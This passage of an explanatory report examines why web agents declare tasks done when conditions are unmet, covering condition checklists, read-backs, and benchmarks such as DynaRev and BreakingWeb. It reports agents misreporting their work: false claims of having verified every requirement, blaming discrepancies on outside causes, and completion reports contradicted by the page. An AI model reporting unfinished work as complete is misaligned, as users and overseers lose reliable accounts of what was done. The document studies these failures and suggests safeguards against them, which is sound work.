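An older error analysis had different results. In 2024, WebVoyager's developers examined the agent's failures on a sample of 300 tasks. The agent got stuck while navigating in 44.4% of the failures and misread or misidentified something on the screen in 24.8%. Another 21.8% were hallucinations, which included giving a cheap product instead of the cheapest one. The remaining 9.0% were classed as prompt misalignment, which included runs where the agent stopped early and warned the user that the task was incomplete.

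Agents that got stuck usually ran out of steps, which is easy to detect. By 2025, Operator's main problem was filtering and sorting, where errors are harder to see. The two analyses used different tasks and categories, so they can't establish a trend, but the difference is what one would expect as agents get better at reaching a results page.

### Splitting a condition into yes-or-no claims

A condition can be too broad to check in one step. If the user wants three hotels with free breakfast, checking one hotel's page isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to break down such conditions for DynaRev, a benchmark of 181 web tasks published in October 2026.

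A language model first divides the request into conditions that each describe one thing. It must keep the original scope and not invent requirements. "Men's Blazers, Black, Size M" becomes four conditions: the type of product, the men's category, the colour and the size. Alternatives stay in one condition. If a request for a "Samsung or LG" monitor were split into a condition for each brand, no monitor could meet both.

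After the run, another prompt turns each condition into claims that are either true or false. The evaluator can settle a simple claim, such as "the answer lists exactly three hotels", by reading the agent's final message. A page claim, such as "this hotel offers free breakfast", needs evidence from a page the agent visited. Every hotel in the answer gets a separate page claim, which fails if the evaluator finds no evidence for it.

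The scoring then works as follows:

z_c = 1 if every claim for condition c holds, and 0 otherwise

q = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

The task succeeds only if q = 1.

Here n is the number of conditions and q is the share the agent met. Suppose the agent finds the right flight to Athens but never opens the price graph. It meets five of the seven conditions, so q is 0.71, and the task fails. The failed conditions also show what the agent still has to do, unlike a bare verdict of "failure".

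Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on tasks that averaged about seven conditions each. The last column of the table is calculated from their published score distribution.

| Model | Average share of conditions met (%) | Tasks with all conditions met (%) | Tasks with at least half met, but not all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8 | 43.1 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5 | 42.5 | 37.6 |
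| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1 | 36.5 | 41.4 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 59.8 | 28.2 | 36.4 |

Results that meet most but not all of a request are therefore common even with recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 produced more of them than complete successes. Zhang and colleagues did not record how often the agents disclosed what was missing, so the table doesn't give a rate of oblivious failures. The ranking also warrants some caution because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the ranked models, helped construct the tasks and judged the results.

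### When the user changes the request

The DynaRev tasks are harder than ordinary ones because the user revises the request during the run. A user might ask for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston and then add that it must not be overnight. After seeing the results, the user might accept an overnight flight if daytime ones cost over $150 more, and later insist on a nonstop flight. The agent has to add some conditions, replace others, and compare fares on the page to determine whether an overnight flight is acceptable.

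The models generally did worse on later revisions. GPT 6.1 Sol met 63.1% of the conditions in the initial request but only 28.5% of those from the fourth revision onwards. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 70.8% to 40.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell less, from 74.3% to 68.7%, although it met only 57.0% on the third revision. These figures probably overstate the effect of revising, because the tasks with many revisions were also more complex, and any revision the agent never received counted as unmet.

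A smaller comparison supports that reading. Zhang and colleagues took 30 tasks in which the revisions only added conditions, and ran them first with all the conditions given at the start, then with the conditions given in stages. Across the five models, giving the conditions in stages raised the score in 48 cases, lowered it in 42 and made no difference in 60.

An agent that responds to a revision right away may still fail to satisfy it. The models responded appropriately within a few actions of a revision about two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 later met 67.7% of the conditions in the revisions it had responded to appropriately, and 62.8% of the conditions in the others. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose the more expensive one.

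In a test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, software rewrote the request whenever the user changed something, merging the original and all revisions into one up-to-date instruction, and left the browser where it was. The average share of conditions met rose from 64.7% to 71.8%, and the agent needed about five fewer steps per task. Resetting the browser without rewriting the request lowered the share to 58.6%, since the agent had to repeat work. Doing both gave the lowest share, 52.5%. The test covered one model and a subset of the tasks, but rewriting takes little work and also saved tokens.

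### Checklists before finishing

A list of conditions is of little use if the agent doesn't consult it. Some developers therefore turn the list into a checklist that the agent updates during the run or has to pass before it can finish.

*Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent with such a checklist. Before the run, a planner writes two to six items of at most ten words, each describing an outcome. After every action, a small model updates the one item that the action affected most, marking it as pending, in progress, completed or failed. The flight request has seven conditions, so at least one item would have to combine two of them. Updating only one item per action can also cause errors when a single click changes several fields. If choosing "One way" clears the date, the date may remain marked as completed.

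On 50 live tasks from Online-Mind2Web, with Gemini 3 Flash as the main model, the agent succeeded 48% of the time with the checklist and 44% without it. This two-task difference could easily be due to chance. Removing the planner's research into how each website works lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. Li and colleagues measured only success, so the checklist may have had an unmeasured effect on oblivious failures.

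*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a general and software-engineering assistant with a stricter rule. Before reporting success, the assistant must compare the result with the original task, and if any check fails, it must keep working. The rule allows no exceptions because a model may otherwise treat a failed check as minor or unrelated. But the model still decides whether each check has passed. A developer could also have the software reject any completion report that doesn't include evidence for every condition.

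Another option is to repeat the conditions throughout the run. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) tests planning under constraints that emerge gradually. In one of its experiments, the model sees every constraint disclosed so far at each turn. Similarly, the DynaRev agents' input at every step included all the active instructions and told them to finish if they had satisfied all of them. The agents also had to cite concrete evidence in the final message. The five models still met every condition in only 28% to 43% of tasks. DynaRev did not test the agents without these reminders, so the reminders may have helped, but they were clearly not enough.

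### Who writes the list, and in how much detail

The user knows best what the request means, but few people will write out seven conditions to find a flight. The agent can easily write the list, but if it does so late in the run, the results it has already found may influence what it writes. A separate model given only the request avoids that problem. For most web tasks, it is probably best to have a separate model draft the list before browsing starts, and to have the user confirm it when a mistake would be serious.

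Two requirements should be separate conditions if the agent could meet one and miss the other, as with a flight's date and its trip type. "Find the right flight" is too broad, because an agent can mark it as met without checking either. Numerical conditions should have exact limits, including whether the end points count, since "fewer than two stops" excludes two and "at most two stops" allows it. More detailed lists take longer to check. Ten hotels with five conditions each produce at least 50 claims to check against web pages, so it makes sense to check only the hotels the agent intends to recommend.

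### Vague words and questions to the user

Superlatives such as "cheapest" and "newest" have a definite meaning once the user has said what to compare. Xue and colleagues treat them as instructions to sort the results. Their automatic judge does not require sorting if the page already shows every available item, because the agent can then find the cheapest by reading the whole list.

"Highly rated" is harder to check because it gives no threshold. Even a phrase with a number can be unclear. A hotel with "5-star reviews" might have an average score of 5.0 or just one 5-star review, and neither makes it a five-star hotel. In DynaRev, the model is instructed to skip purely subjective words such as "nice" and keep any concrete requirement that comes with them. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs definite verdicts, but an agent that did the same for a real user would silently drop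 part of the request. The agent could instead adopt a threshold, such as a rating of at least 4.5, and state it in the answer so that the user can object.

Asking the user is better when the possible readings lead to different results and a wrong guess would be harmful or hard to undo. Before booking a hotel for "next Friday", an agent should confirm the date. For the price graph, the agent can cover the period up to the end of February without asking, since that satisfies both readings of "two months". DynaRev provides no evidence on whether asking helps, because its agents had instructions never to ask the user for more information.

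Research on conversational agents shows why guessing is risky. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated user behaviours that made agents fail on solvable tasks. Many of these users gave sparse information or made their requests bit by bit. The researchers compared successful and failed runs of GPT-5.4 on the same tasks and linked such behaviour to the agent losing track of parts of the request, relying on unverified information and committing to an answer too early. These links are associations, and the search deliberately looked for difficult users, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

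### When the checklist has the same gap

A model that overlooks "one-way" when it plans the search may also overlook it when it writes the checklist, and the agent will then pass its own test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes something close to this on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. An agent running on Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks and wrote a final report for 35 of them. In all 35 reports, it stated that it had verified every requirement. The agent had no access to the official test, so it had to write its own, as a web agent that checks itself must also do. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something outside its own work.

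Using a different model for the checklist helps only if the two models tend to miss different things. Comparing the list with the request in both directions is a more direct safeguard. When Zhang and colleagues constructed their tasks, they had a model match every condition to the instruction it came from, then look for requirements in the instructions that no condition covered. An agent could do the same with the flight request. If its list contains only the two cities, the date, the passenger and the price graph, the phrases "one-way" and "for the next two months" will have no match. These unmatched phrases show which conditions are missing, so the model doing the comparison doesn't have to remember them.

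This comparison can still miss a condition that the agent has softened, because a model might accept "low fare" as a match for "cheapest". Copying the user's words into each condition makes that less likely and makes the list easier for the user to check.

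## Confirming that the site kept what was entered

An agent can list every condition correctly, enter them all, and still receive results for something else, because websites sometimes change or discard what a visitor enters. To rule this out, the agent has to look at the page again after acting and compare it with the request.

### How a date gets reset

Abuelsaad and colleagues list a date that Google Flights reset because its format was wrong as one cause of Agent-E's oblivious failures. They don't describe the run, so the example below, based on the Dublin to Athens request, has invented details.

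1. The agent clicks on the departure field and types "30/12/2026". The site is using American conventions and expects the month first.
2. The field displays the typed text. The browser reports no error.
3. The agent clicks "Search". As the field loses focus, the site's code tries to interpret the text, finds no thirtieth month, and restores the default date, 12 December.
4. The search runs with the default date, and a normal list of flights from Dublin to Athens appears.
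5. The agent picks a flight for €94 and reports this as the fare for 30 December. The fare on the 30th is actually €240.

The traveller has no reason to doubt the answer, because the route is right and the price is plausible. The agent could have caught the mistake at step 4, since a results page normally shows the date searched for.

An ambiguous date can cause the same failure without any reset. If the traveller wanted to fly on 5 January and the agent typed "05/01/2027", the site would accept it as 1 May.

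### Why the agent misses it

The agent may have read the page too early. In the illustration, the field shows "30/12/2026" straight after typing and resets only at the next click. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 open-source agents and found timing faults of this general kind in 20% of them. In these faults, the status reported to the agent no longer matches the live page.

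The date may also be missing from the agent's view of the page. Browsers store the contents of a text box separately from the page's ordinary text. Agent-E can request a page in three forms, and its developers recommend the text-only form, which contains just the ordinary text, for extracting information. An agent that uses this form to look for a fare may see all the flights and prices on the results page but not the date in the search box. To see the date, it would also have to request the list of input fields.

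An agent may treat its own action as proof of the result. Agent-E's planner relies on summaries from the navigation agent, which starts each step with no memory of earlier ones. If the navigation agent reports that it set the departure date to 30 December, the planner has a record only of what the navigation agent tried to do, and nothing in the planner's context contradicts the report.

These faults often lie in the software between the model and the page, so a better model won't necessarily remove them. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in which the agent's view of a task no longer matched the live interface. In 119 of them, the agent did the wrong thing and no error stopped it. One desktop agent typed a WhatsApp message, but its click on the send button landed on the agent's own transparent status window, which covered the button, so the message was never sent.

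The faults are widespread, since Shao and colleagues found at least two types in 90% of the agents. But the 335 failures don't measure how often a typical run goes wrong, because the researchers confirmed 99 faults from bug reports, then searched the other agents for the same mistakes and counted each one they could reproduce. Only 16 of the 40 agents were web agents, and the sample also included desktop and mobile agents.

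### Reporting changes to the agent

Agent-E has a feature called change observation, which gives the navigation agent a description of what happened on the page after each action. It uses MutationObserver, a browser function that notifies a program when elements, text or attributes in the DOM change. It also monitors selected attributes, such as the one that marks a menu as open. Ordinary code then turns the changes into a sentence. After a click, for example, the agent may read that a popup has appeared and which elements it contains.

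Change observation works well for actions that are only half finished. When the agent types "Dublin" into a flight search, the site may open a list of airports and require a choice. An agent that isn't told about the list may treat the departure airport as set. Change observation shows the agent that it still has to select one.

Agent-E already had this feature when it missed the date reset. Abuelsaad and colleagues don't explain why, but the design has several limits that could account for it:

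- A site's code can replace the contents of a text box without changing the DOM tree, in which case MutationObserver sends no notification.
- The software watches for changes immediately after an action. If the next click triggers the reset, any notification arrives together with all the changes from the loading results.
- The feature describes changes but doesn't judge them. A message that the date is now 12 December helps only if the agent compares it with the request.

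Abuelsaad and colleagues give examples of change observation helping, but they did not run Agent-E without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Comparing snapshots and reading values back

Avenir-Web, Li and colleagues' agent with the checklist described earlier, has two further checks. The first compares the page's visible text, interactive elements, focus, address, scroll position and popups before and after each action. If a click or typed entry changes none of these, the software marks the action as failed, even if the browser reported no error. This catches a click on a dead button but would not catch the date reset, because the page changes a great deal when the wrong results load.

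For the second check, the agent reads the field's value from the browser after typing and compares it with the text it meant to enter. If they differ, it tries again, first by targeting the field through the page's structure, then by searching for other fields that might be the right one.

A read-back is closer to what the flight request needs, but in the illustration, a check immediately after step 1 would pass because the site has not yet processed the date. The agent has to read the date after the field loses focus or, better still, on the results page. It also has to compare dates rather than text. If the site accepts the date and displays it as "Wed, Dec 30", an exact comparison with "30/12/2026" would fail even though the date is correct.

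Dates chosen from a calendar need a read-back too. On recreation.gov, Avenir-Web had to check permits for the following Saturday. It opened a calendar, clicked "31" and then clicked "Check Availability". Li and colleagues describe the read-back only for typed text, so a click on the wrong day would have passed the snapshot comparison as long as something on the page changed. They didn't test the agent without the read-back, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

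If an agent compares a field only with what it entered, it will miss its own mistakes, because a wrong date that the site kept still matches the entry. In a 2025 test for TechCrunch, a journalist asked the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to book a parking space, and it entered the wrong dates. The agent has to compare the field with the user's request, which is another reason to keep the user's own words in the list of conditions.

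### Reading the record after submission

A page can show the right value for a purchase, booking or setting even if the server hasn't saved it. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro had to turn off two kinds of email notification on Steam, a games store. It turned off both but did not scroll down to the "Save Changes" button, so Steam never stored the new settings. If the agent had checked the two settings then, they would have looked correct. To catch the mistake, it would have had to reload the page and check them again.

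The table lists each fault with the check that would expose it. It includes the faults described so far and one that the next experiment tests at length.

| Fault | What the page shows | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A click has no effect | The same page as before | Comparing snapshots |
| The site is waiting for a choice from a menu | An open menu | Change observation |
| The site resets the date | Normal results for another day | Reading the date on the results page |
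| The agent enters the wrong date | The date the agent entered | Comparing the date with the request |
| The agent doesn't press "Save" | The requested setting | Reloading the page and reading the setting again |
| The server ignores a request that appears to succeed | A message of success | Opening the order or record |

### BreakingWeb: the same tasks on altered sites

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues published BreakingWeb, a benchmark that measures how agents cope when a website does not work as expected. It has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, including versions of Gmail, Amazon and Booking. Each agent attempts every task twice, once on the normal site and once on a version with a planted complication, with the same instruction and criterion for success.

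The complications include near-identical products, temporary server errors, outdated data and false success messages. Yin and colleagues accepted a complication only if an agent could detect it and a competent user could work around it with a few extra actions. They scored each run on the backend state alone and ignored the agent's own account of it.

Six agents used the Browser Use software, which gave them each page as text. The last column of the table shows what share of completion reports on the altered sites were wrong.

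| Model | Passed, normal site (%) | Passed, altered site (%) | Drop (points) | Wrong share, altered site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 | 27.6 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2 | 42.6 | 20.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 | 26.2 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 | 22.9 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 22.2 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1 | 15.2 | 17.9 | 85 |

The pass rate fell by 22.9 percentage points on average. Agents failed about half of the tasks they had solved on the normal site, but that figure exaggerates the effect because an agent may fail a task it solved before even if nothing has changed. The drop in the pass rate is the better measure because it also counts the tasks on which an agent happened to do better the second time.

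Yin and colleagues were able to classify 1,841 failures. In 75% of these, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Another 250 failures fitted none of their categories, mostly because the agent never declared the run finished. Including those lowers the share to 66%.

The agents already had instructions to verify that the task was complete before finishing, but a general reminder like this is evidently not enough. It doesn't specify what to check, and an agent that has just seen a success message may conclude that it has verified the task.

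Four of the agents reported finishing at least 99% of their runs on the altered sites. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported finishing only about 65%, but more than half of those reports were wrong, and the two were not noticeably better than the other agents at telling when they had succeeded.

Yin and colleagues also tested three agents that saw only screenshots. Their pass rates were much lower to begin with, and 57% of their classified failures were problems with acting on the page, such as repeating the same click. When these agents declared a run finished, they were wrong 65% to 94% of the time. Such agents need to operate the page reliably before a read-back can help much.

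#### False messages of success

One group of complications, which Yin and colleagues call fabricated success, directly tests whether an agent checks what the site saved. When the agent submits something, such as an item for its shopping cart, the altered site intercepts the request and returns a normal confirmation, sometimes with a green "Saved" banner, but the server records nothing. The site works normally again after a set number of intercepted requests, so an agent that opens the cart, finds it empty and tries again can complete the task.

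Fabricated success featured in 504 of the 3,114 runs on altered sites, and 70% of those 504 runs failed. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% depending on the model, and GPT-5.4 mini had the highest. The 70% is only slightly above the 67% failure rate for all runs on altered sites. The drop in pass rate from the normal sites is more informative. It was 51.5 points in a group of tasks where ignored requests were the only complication, and 4.8 points in a group where the only complication was near-identical items. The two groups contained different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

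A smaller experiment by Yin and colleagues supports this. They kept the tasks the same and varied the number of ignored requests from zero to three. The pass rates of all three agents they tested fell with each additional ignored request.

In one typical run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on the Amazon site. It submitted the return, received the false confirmation and declared the run finished at step 5. It never checked the order's status, which would have shown that no return existed. On the normal site, the same agent completed the task.

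In another run, the same model worked around a visible error but accepted a false confirmation. Its task, on a version of the share-trading site Robinhood, was to sell its worst-performing holding and buy more of the best one. When the site returned an error, the agent found another way to place the order. The site then returned a false confirmation that gave the order's status as "pending". The agent reported that it had sold 92 shares and successfully placed both orders, although no sale or purchase had gone through and the page contained evidence contradicting its report.

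#### How people did

People attempted 140 of the tasks on both versions of the sites. On their first attempt, their pass rate was 76.4% on the normal sites and 66.4% on the altered ones. When they repeated each task immediately after a reset, the rates were 80.7% and 75.0%. These drops of 10.0 and 5.7 points are much smaller than the agents' average drop of 22.9 points.

People's first attempts are the fairer comparison with the agents, because the agents kept no memory between runs. People failed a third of the altered tasks on their first attempt, so some of the complications were hard for people too. Only four people, all research collaborators, supplied the main human results. When other people repeated some of the tasks, their success or failure matched the original result in 68.6% of cases. The human figures show that the tasks can be solved, but small differences between them mean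 little.

#### What the rates apply to

The faults in BreakingWeb were planted, so its wrong-answer rates of 54% to 85% apply only when a site has already gone wrong in a way that an agent could notice. Estimating how often users would receive a false report also requires knowing how often real websites drop a request or show outdated data, which BreakingWeb doesn't measure. The results also depend on the mix of faults. The agents' pass rates fell by 10 to 19 points when the three largest groups of complications were excluded.

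The normal sites are closer to ordinary conditions, though they are still simplified copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 28% of the tasks on them. If it reported those failed runs as finished as often as it did on the altered sites, more than a quarter of its completion reports would have been wrong, even with no planted fault.

The models date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. All three companies have since released newer ones, which may well check more often. Until someone runs those on these tasks, the figures are best treated as evidence of a weakness to test for.

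### Switches that were already in the right position

An agent should also read a setting before changing it. Clicking a toggle, the sliding switch on many settings pages, reverses its current state. If a user asks an agent to turn off marketing emails and they are already off, a click turns them on.

Ramesh and colleagues tested eight models on 200 privacy and security tasks across 28 live websites. In 98 of the tasks, the agent had to deal with at least one toggle. The table shows how many of those 98 each model completed and how many it failed because of the toggle. It omits other failures, such as running out of time.

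| Model | Toggle tasks completed | Lost because of the toggle | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 45 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 47 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 | 49 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21 | 64 | 65 |

Four of the eight models failed more than 45% of the toggle tasks because of the toggle. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini often ran out of time or steps before making an identifiable mistake, so their low figures don't mean that they handled toggles well.

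The attribution to toggles is less certain than the success counts. A language model read the explanation for each failure and decided which element had caused it, and the researchers checked a sample. In the April 2026 preprint by Ramesh and colleagues, the same analysis attributed 10 of GPT-5.1's failures to toggles rather than 49, although the model completed almost the same number of tasks. The published counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro also add up to 101, but there were only 98 tasks, so at least one count is slightly wrong.

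A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing outcomes directly. For 62 tasks, Ramesh and colleagues gave the same instruction in two runs, one starting with the relevant switches on and the other with them off. Most of the tasks involved turning something off, so a change was usually needed only when the setting started on. Five of the eight models did better from that position. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 tasks only when the setting started on and 8 only when it started off. Gemini 3 Pro solved 47 of the 62 from both positions. The pattern suggests that many agents click because the instruction mentions a change, without first checking whether one is needed.

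The researchers' own software shows how to avoid this. To prepare each website, they wrote a script that reads a switch's position from attributes in the page's code. If the position is already right, the script leaves the switch alone. Otherwise, it clicks the switch and checks that the position has changed. On sites where the attributes are missing, the script infers the position from the switch's styling. An agent could do the same, though on a page like Steam's it would also have to save and reload.

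### What read-backs cost

How much the check slows the agent depends mainly on whether it involves the language model. Ordinary code can read a field's value and compare it with the intended one almost instantly. If the model has to look at the page again, the agent needs at least one more call. Agent-E averaged 25 calls and just under 170 seconds per task, so each additional call would have added roughly seven seconds. On Google Flights, one more call would have increased the number of calls by about 2%.

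Agents usually have steps to spare. In BreakingWeb, they could take up to 40 actions, and fewer than 1% of runs reached that limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after five steps when it returned the Amazon item, and opening the order would have taken one or two more. A higher limit alone wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already ended the task. For people, the complications in BreakingWeb raised the median time by 8% on the first attempt and 23% on the second, including the time spent noticing and repairing the problem.

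Checking every field after every action would still be wasteful, and a check can come too early to catch the fault, as the date reset shows. For the flight request, the agent can check every condition except the two about the price graph by looking once at the results page. It should do this before it chooses a fare, and again if it later changes any search settings. For a purchase or booking, it is worth reading the form before submission and the order afterwards, since a mistake in the form may be expensive to undo.

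Developers can also look for missing checks before they release an agent. Shao and colleagues built a tool that scans an agent's code for the kinds of fault they had found. On 20 additional applications, it detected 76.8% of the faults, and 57.3% of its warnings were correct. A developer would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every four real faults the tool finds, which is tolerable for a check that doesn't slow the agent down.

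A read-back is usually harmless, but the agent's next action may not be. If an order doesn't appear on the orders page, the server may have ignored it, or the page may be showing old data. BreakingWeb includes both kinds of complication. Submitting the order again is right if the server ignored it, but may buy the item twice if the page is out of date. The agent should therefore reload the page and wait before trying again. If the order still doesn't appear and a duplicate would cost the user money, the agent should stop and report what it found.

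## Checking search results against the request

A site's search results may not satisfy the request even when the site has kept every value the agent entered. A shop or travel site earns nothing from an empty page, so it often fills the list with items that meet only some of the conditions. It is easy to assume that site search is perfect and every result fits, because a page of results looks like an answer. Abuelsaad and colleagues named this assumption as one cause of Agent-E's oblivious failures.

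### Why results miss conditions

A search box mostly looks for text that resembles the query. It can find "Samsung" in a product's title, but it may treat "under $300" or "cheapest" as just more words to match.

Some sites also widen a search that finds too little. *MACS* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that starts dropping the least important conditions when fewer than three products match. It never relaxes a price ceiling or a brand exclusion, and it tells the user which conditions it has loosened. If a shop did the same without telling the user, its near matches would look like exact ones.

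Sponsored items can appear above better matches because the seller has paid for the position. The default order, often labelled "recommended" or "relevance", may not put the cheapest or best-rated item first either.

Filters and searches can fail without an error message. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which presents a method for improving agents' instructions from experience, includes two rules about this. On a shop's administration pages, typing text into a filter does nothing until the agent clicks "Apply Filters". In a shop's search box, pressing Enter often fails or reloads the homepage, so the agent must check that the URL has changed to that of a results page before it reads anything. An agent that doesn't follow these rules may mistake an unfiltered list or the homepage's products for its search results.

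The table shows how this could affect the Dublin to Athens request. It lists five invented results that might appear near the top of the page.

| Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Belfast to Athens, 30 December, €150 | No. The site has included nearby airports |
| Dublin to Athens, sponsored, "from €94" | No. The price is the lowest for any date that month |
| Dublin to Athens, 30 December, €120 | No. The fare is half the price of a return ticket |
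| Dublin to Athens via Frankfurt, 30 December, €240 | Yes |
| Dublin to Athens nonstop, 30 December, €310 | Yes |

The connecting flight fits the request because the user didn't ask for a nonstop one. An agent that filters it out has added its own condition, and is wrong if it then calls the €310 flight the cheapest. The agent should still mention the stop, since many travellers would pay €70 to avoid it.

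### Filters and keywords

*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents handle different kinds of shopping condition. Its 150 requests combined product attributes such as brand and colour, filters such as a minimum rating or free delivery, and sorting preferences such as lowest price first. It scored each kind separately, and the table gives the percentage of requests on which each system succeeded.

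| System | Attributes | Filters | Sorting | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 12.7 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| SeeAct | 52.0 | 22.4 | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| WebVoyager | 40.7 | 38.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 |
| Browser Use | 36.0 | 34.3 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.3 | 44.0 | 52.9 | 30.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60.0 | 46.2 | 58.8 | 30.0 |

The first four systems, all web agents, did best on attributes and worst on sorting. A product's title often gives its brand or colour, so a keyword search can match these attributes, whereas filtering and sorting usually require the site's own controls. One agent could not set a price range because it had no way to drag the slider. Agents also typed overly specific queries and, when these failed, did not try broader ones. When a product's page showed that the product did not meet a condition, they rarely went back to consider others.

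The last two are deep research systems, which search many pages and write a report. They had the same overall success rate but tended to fail differently. OpenAI's system sometimes reported a matching product when none existed. Gemini more often reported that it had failed and suggested near alternatives, which is far more useful to a shopper. GPT-4o judged the web agents' runs and agreed with human judges in 80% to 86% of cases, so small differences between those agents mean little.

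An agent's use of filters can also depend on things unrelated to the request. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025), agents looked for hotels on a booking site. GPT-4o applied at least one filter in 9 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 68 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 88. When the site switched to image-only advertising banners, GPT-4o's count rose to 30 and Claude's to 88, while Gemini's fell to 38.

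In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of tasks on more than 50 websites. Each task requires evidence from at least two pages, so no single search result can answer it. One task was to find the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair had the higher customer rating. Each pair has its own page, so an agent that finds only one page has half the information it needs.

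The agents, Browser Use and AgentOccam running on GPT-4o, often succeeded on fewer than 20% to 30% of the tasks, while people succeeded on 85%. Huang and colleagues then examined a random sample of 100 failed tasks:

- In 90%, the agent did not reach all the required pages.
- In 40%, it relied too much on the site's search box, often with poorly worded queries that returned irrelevant or overly broad results.
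- In 40%, it stopped early with only part of the evidence.

The categories overlap, so the figures don't show how many failures the search box caused. The 90% partly reflects the design of the tasks, since a task that needs several pages gives an agent several chances to miss one. Human reviewers confirmed only 87% of a sample of the reference answers, but flaws in those answers can't explain the gap between agents and people. The age of the model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may explain some of it.

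### Testing the candidates

An agent can avoid most of these errors with a fixed procedure:

1. Use filters or advanced search for every condition they cover, and keep the keywords for the kind of thing the user wants.
2. Confirm on the results page that every filter is active, and check again after changing the query or the sort order.
3. Sort by whatever the user wants to minimise or maximise.
4. Open each serious candidate and test it against every condition, including those the filters should have handled.
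5. Look past the first page before claiming that something is the cheapest or that nothing fits.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which an agent did the fourth step well. UI-TARS, a screenshot-based agent, had to search for camping products, find the one weighing 0.3 lbs and add it to the cart. The first of three results, a sleeping bag, had the right weight. The agent still opened the other two, lanterns weighing 2.5 and 3.8 lbs, before returning to the sleeping bag. The extra checks didn't change its choice, but they showed that only one product matched. If a second product had also weighed 0.3 lbs, the agent could have told the user that the request was ambiguous.

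Many agents accept a result too soon. *HarnessX* (2026) analyses the failures that remained on WebShop, a simulated online shop, after an automatic process had corrected many of the agent's navigation errors. In the largest group, 46% of the failures, the agent chose something from the wrong category or accepted a weak match before comparing alternatives. Another 17% involved colours, and in some of these the agent was too strict. For example, an agent might reject a "wine" coloured item for a user who wanted red, although the shop used the word for a shade of red. A literal comparison is enough for a date or an airport code, but descriptive words need some interpretation.

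The evidence for each condition has to come from the page. In *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to identify a scientific paper with more than 50 references and five spectra in its sixth figure. It found a plausible paper and, without counting the references, reported that it met the first condition because such a number was "typical for this journal and topic". An agent could make the same mistake with a flight by assuming that a low fare is one-way.

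### "Cheapest" and "none exists"

The number of results an agent needs to check depends on what it intends to claim. For the Dublin to Athens request, any flight that meets all the conditions will do, so the agent needs to find only one. To find the cheapest flight, it can sort by price and take the first one that fits, since every later result costs at least as much. This shortcut fails if the listed prices leave out compulsory charges such as delivery. The agent then has to continue until the listed price exceeds the lowest full price it has found.

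A claim that nothing fits requires much more checking. Tang and colleagues gave AI systems 103 research tasks written by experts, and the agents often treated an unsuccessful search as proof that no answer existed. One task was to find mutations of a particular gene with a strong statistical link to amyloid deposits in the brain. The agent tried keyword searches, saw no direct match on the first page of results, and stopped. It reported that it could not find any evidence in the available literature or public databases, although the task had an answer.

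The agent's message sounds like an admission of failure, but a reader could easily take it as a finding that the link does not exist. Tang and colleagues suggest that a better approach is to look up the brain trait in a database of genetic studies and then select the gene. They don't say how often agents gave up in this way.

A web agent should likewise expand any hidden results, go through the remaining pages and try another wording before it reports that nothing fits. It should also say what it searched. The user can check a statement such as "No nonstop flights among the 34 results for 30 December", which remains true even if another site lists a nonstop flight.

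### How position influences the choice

When several results fit, their order on the page can decide which one the agent picks. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured this with a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random and also varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose a good product for a typical person. The researchers described the choices with this formula:

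P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈))

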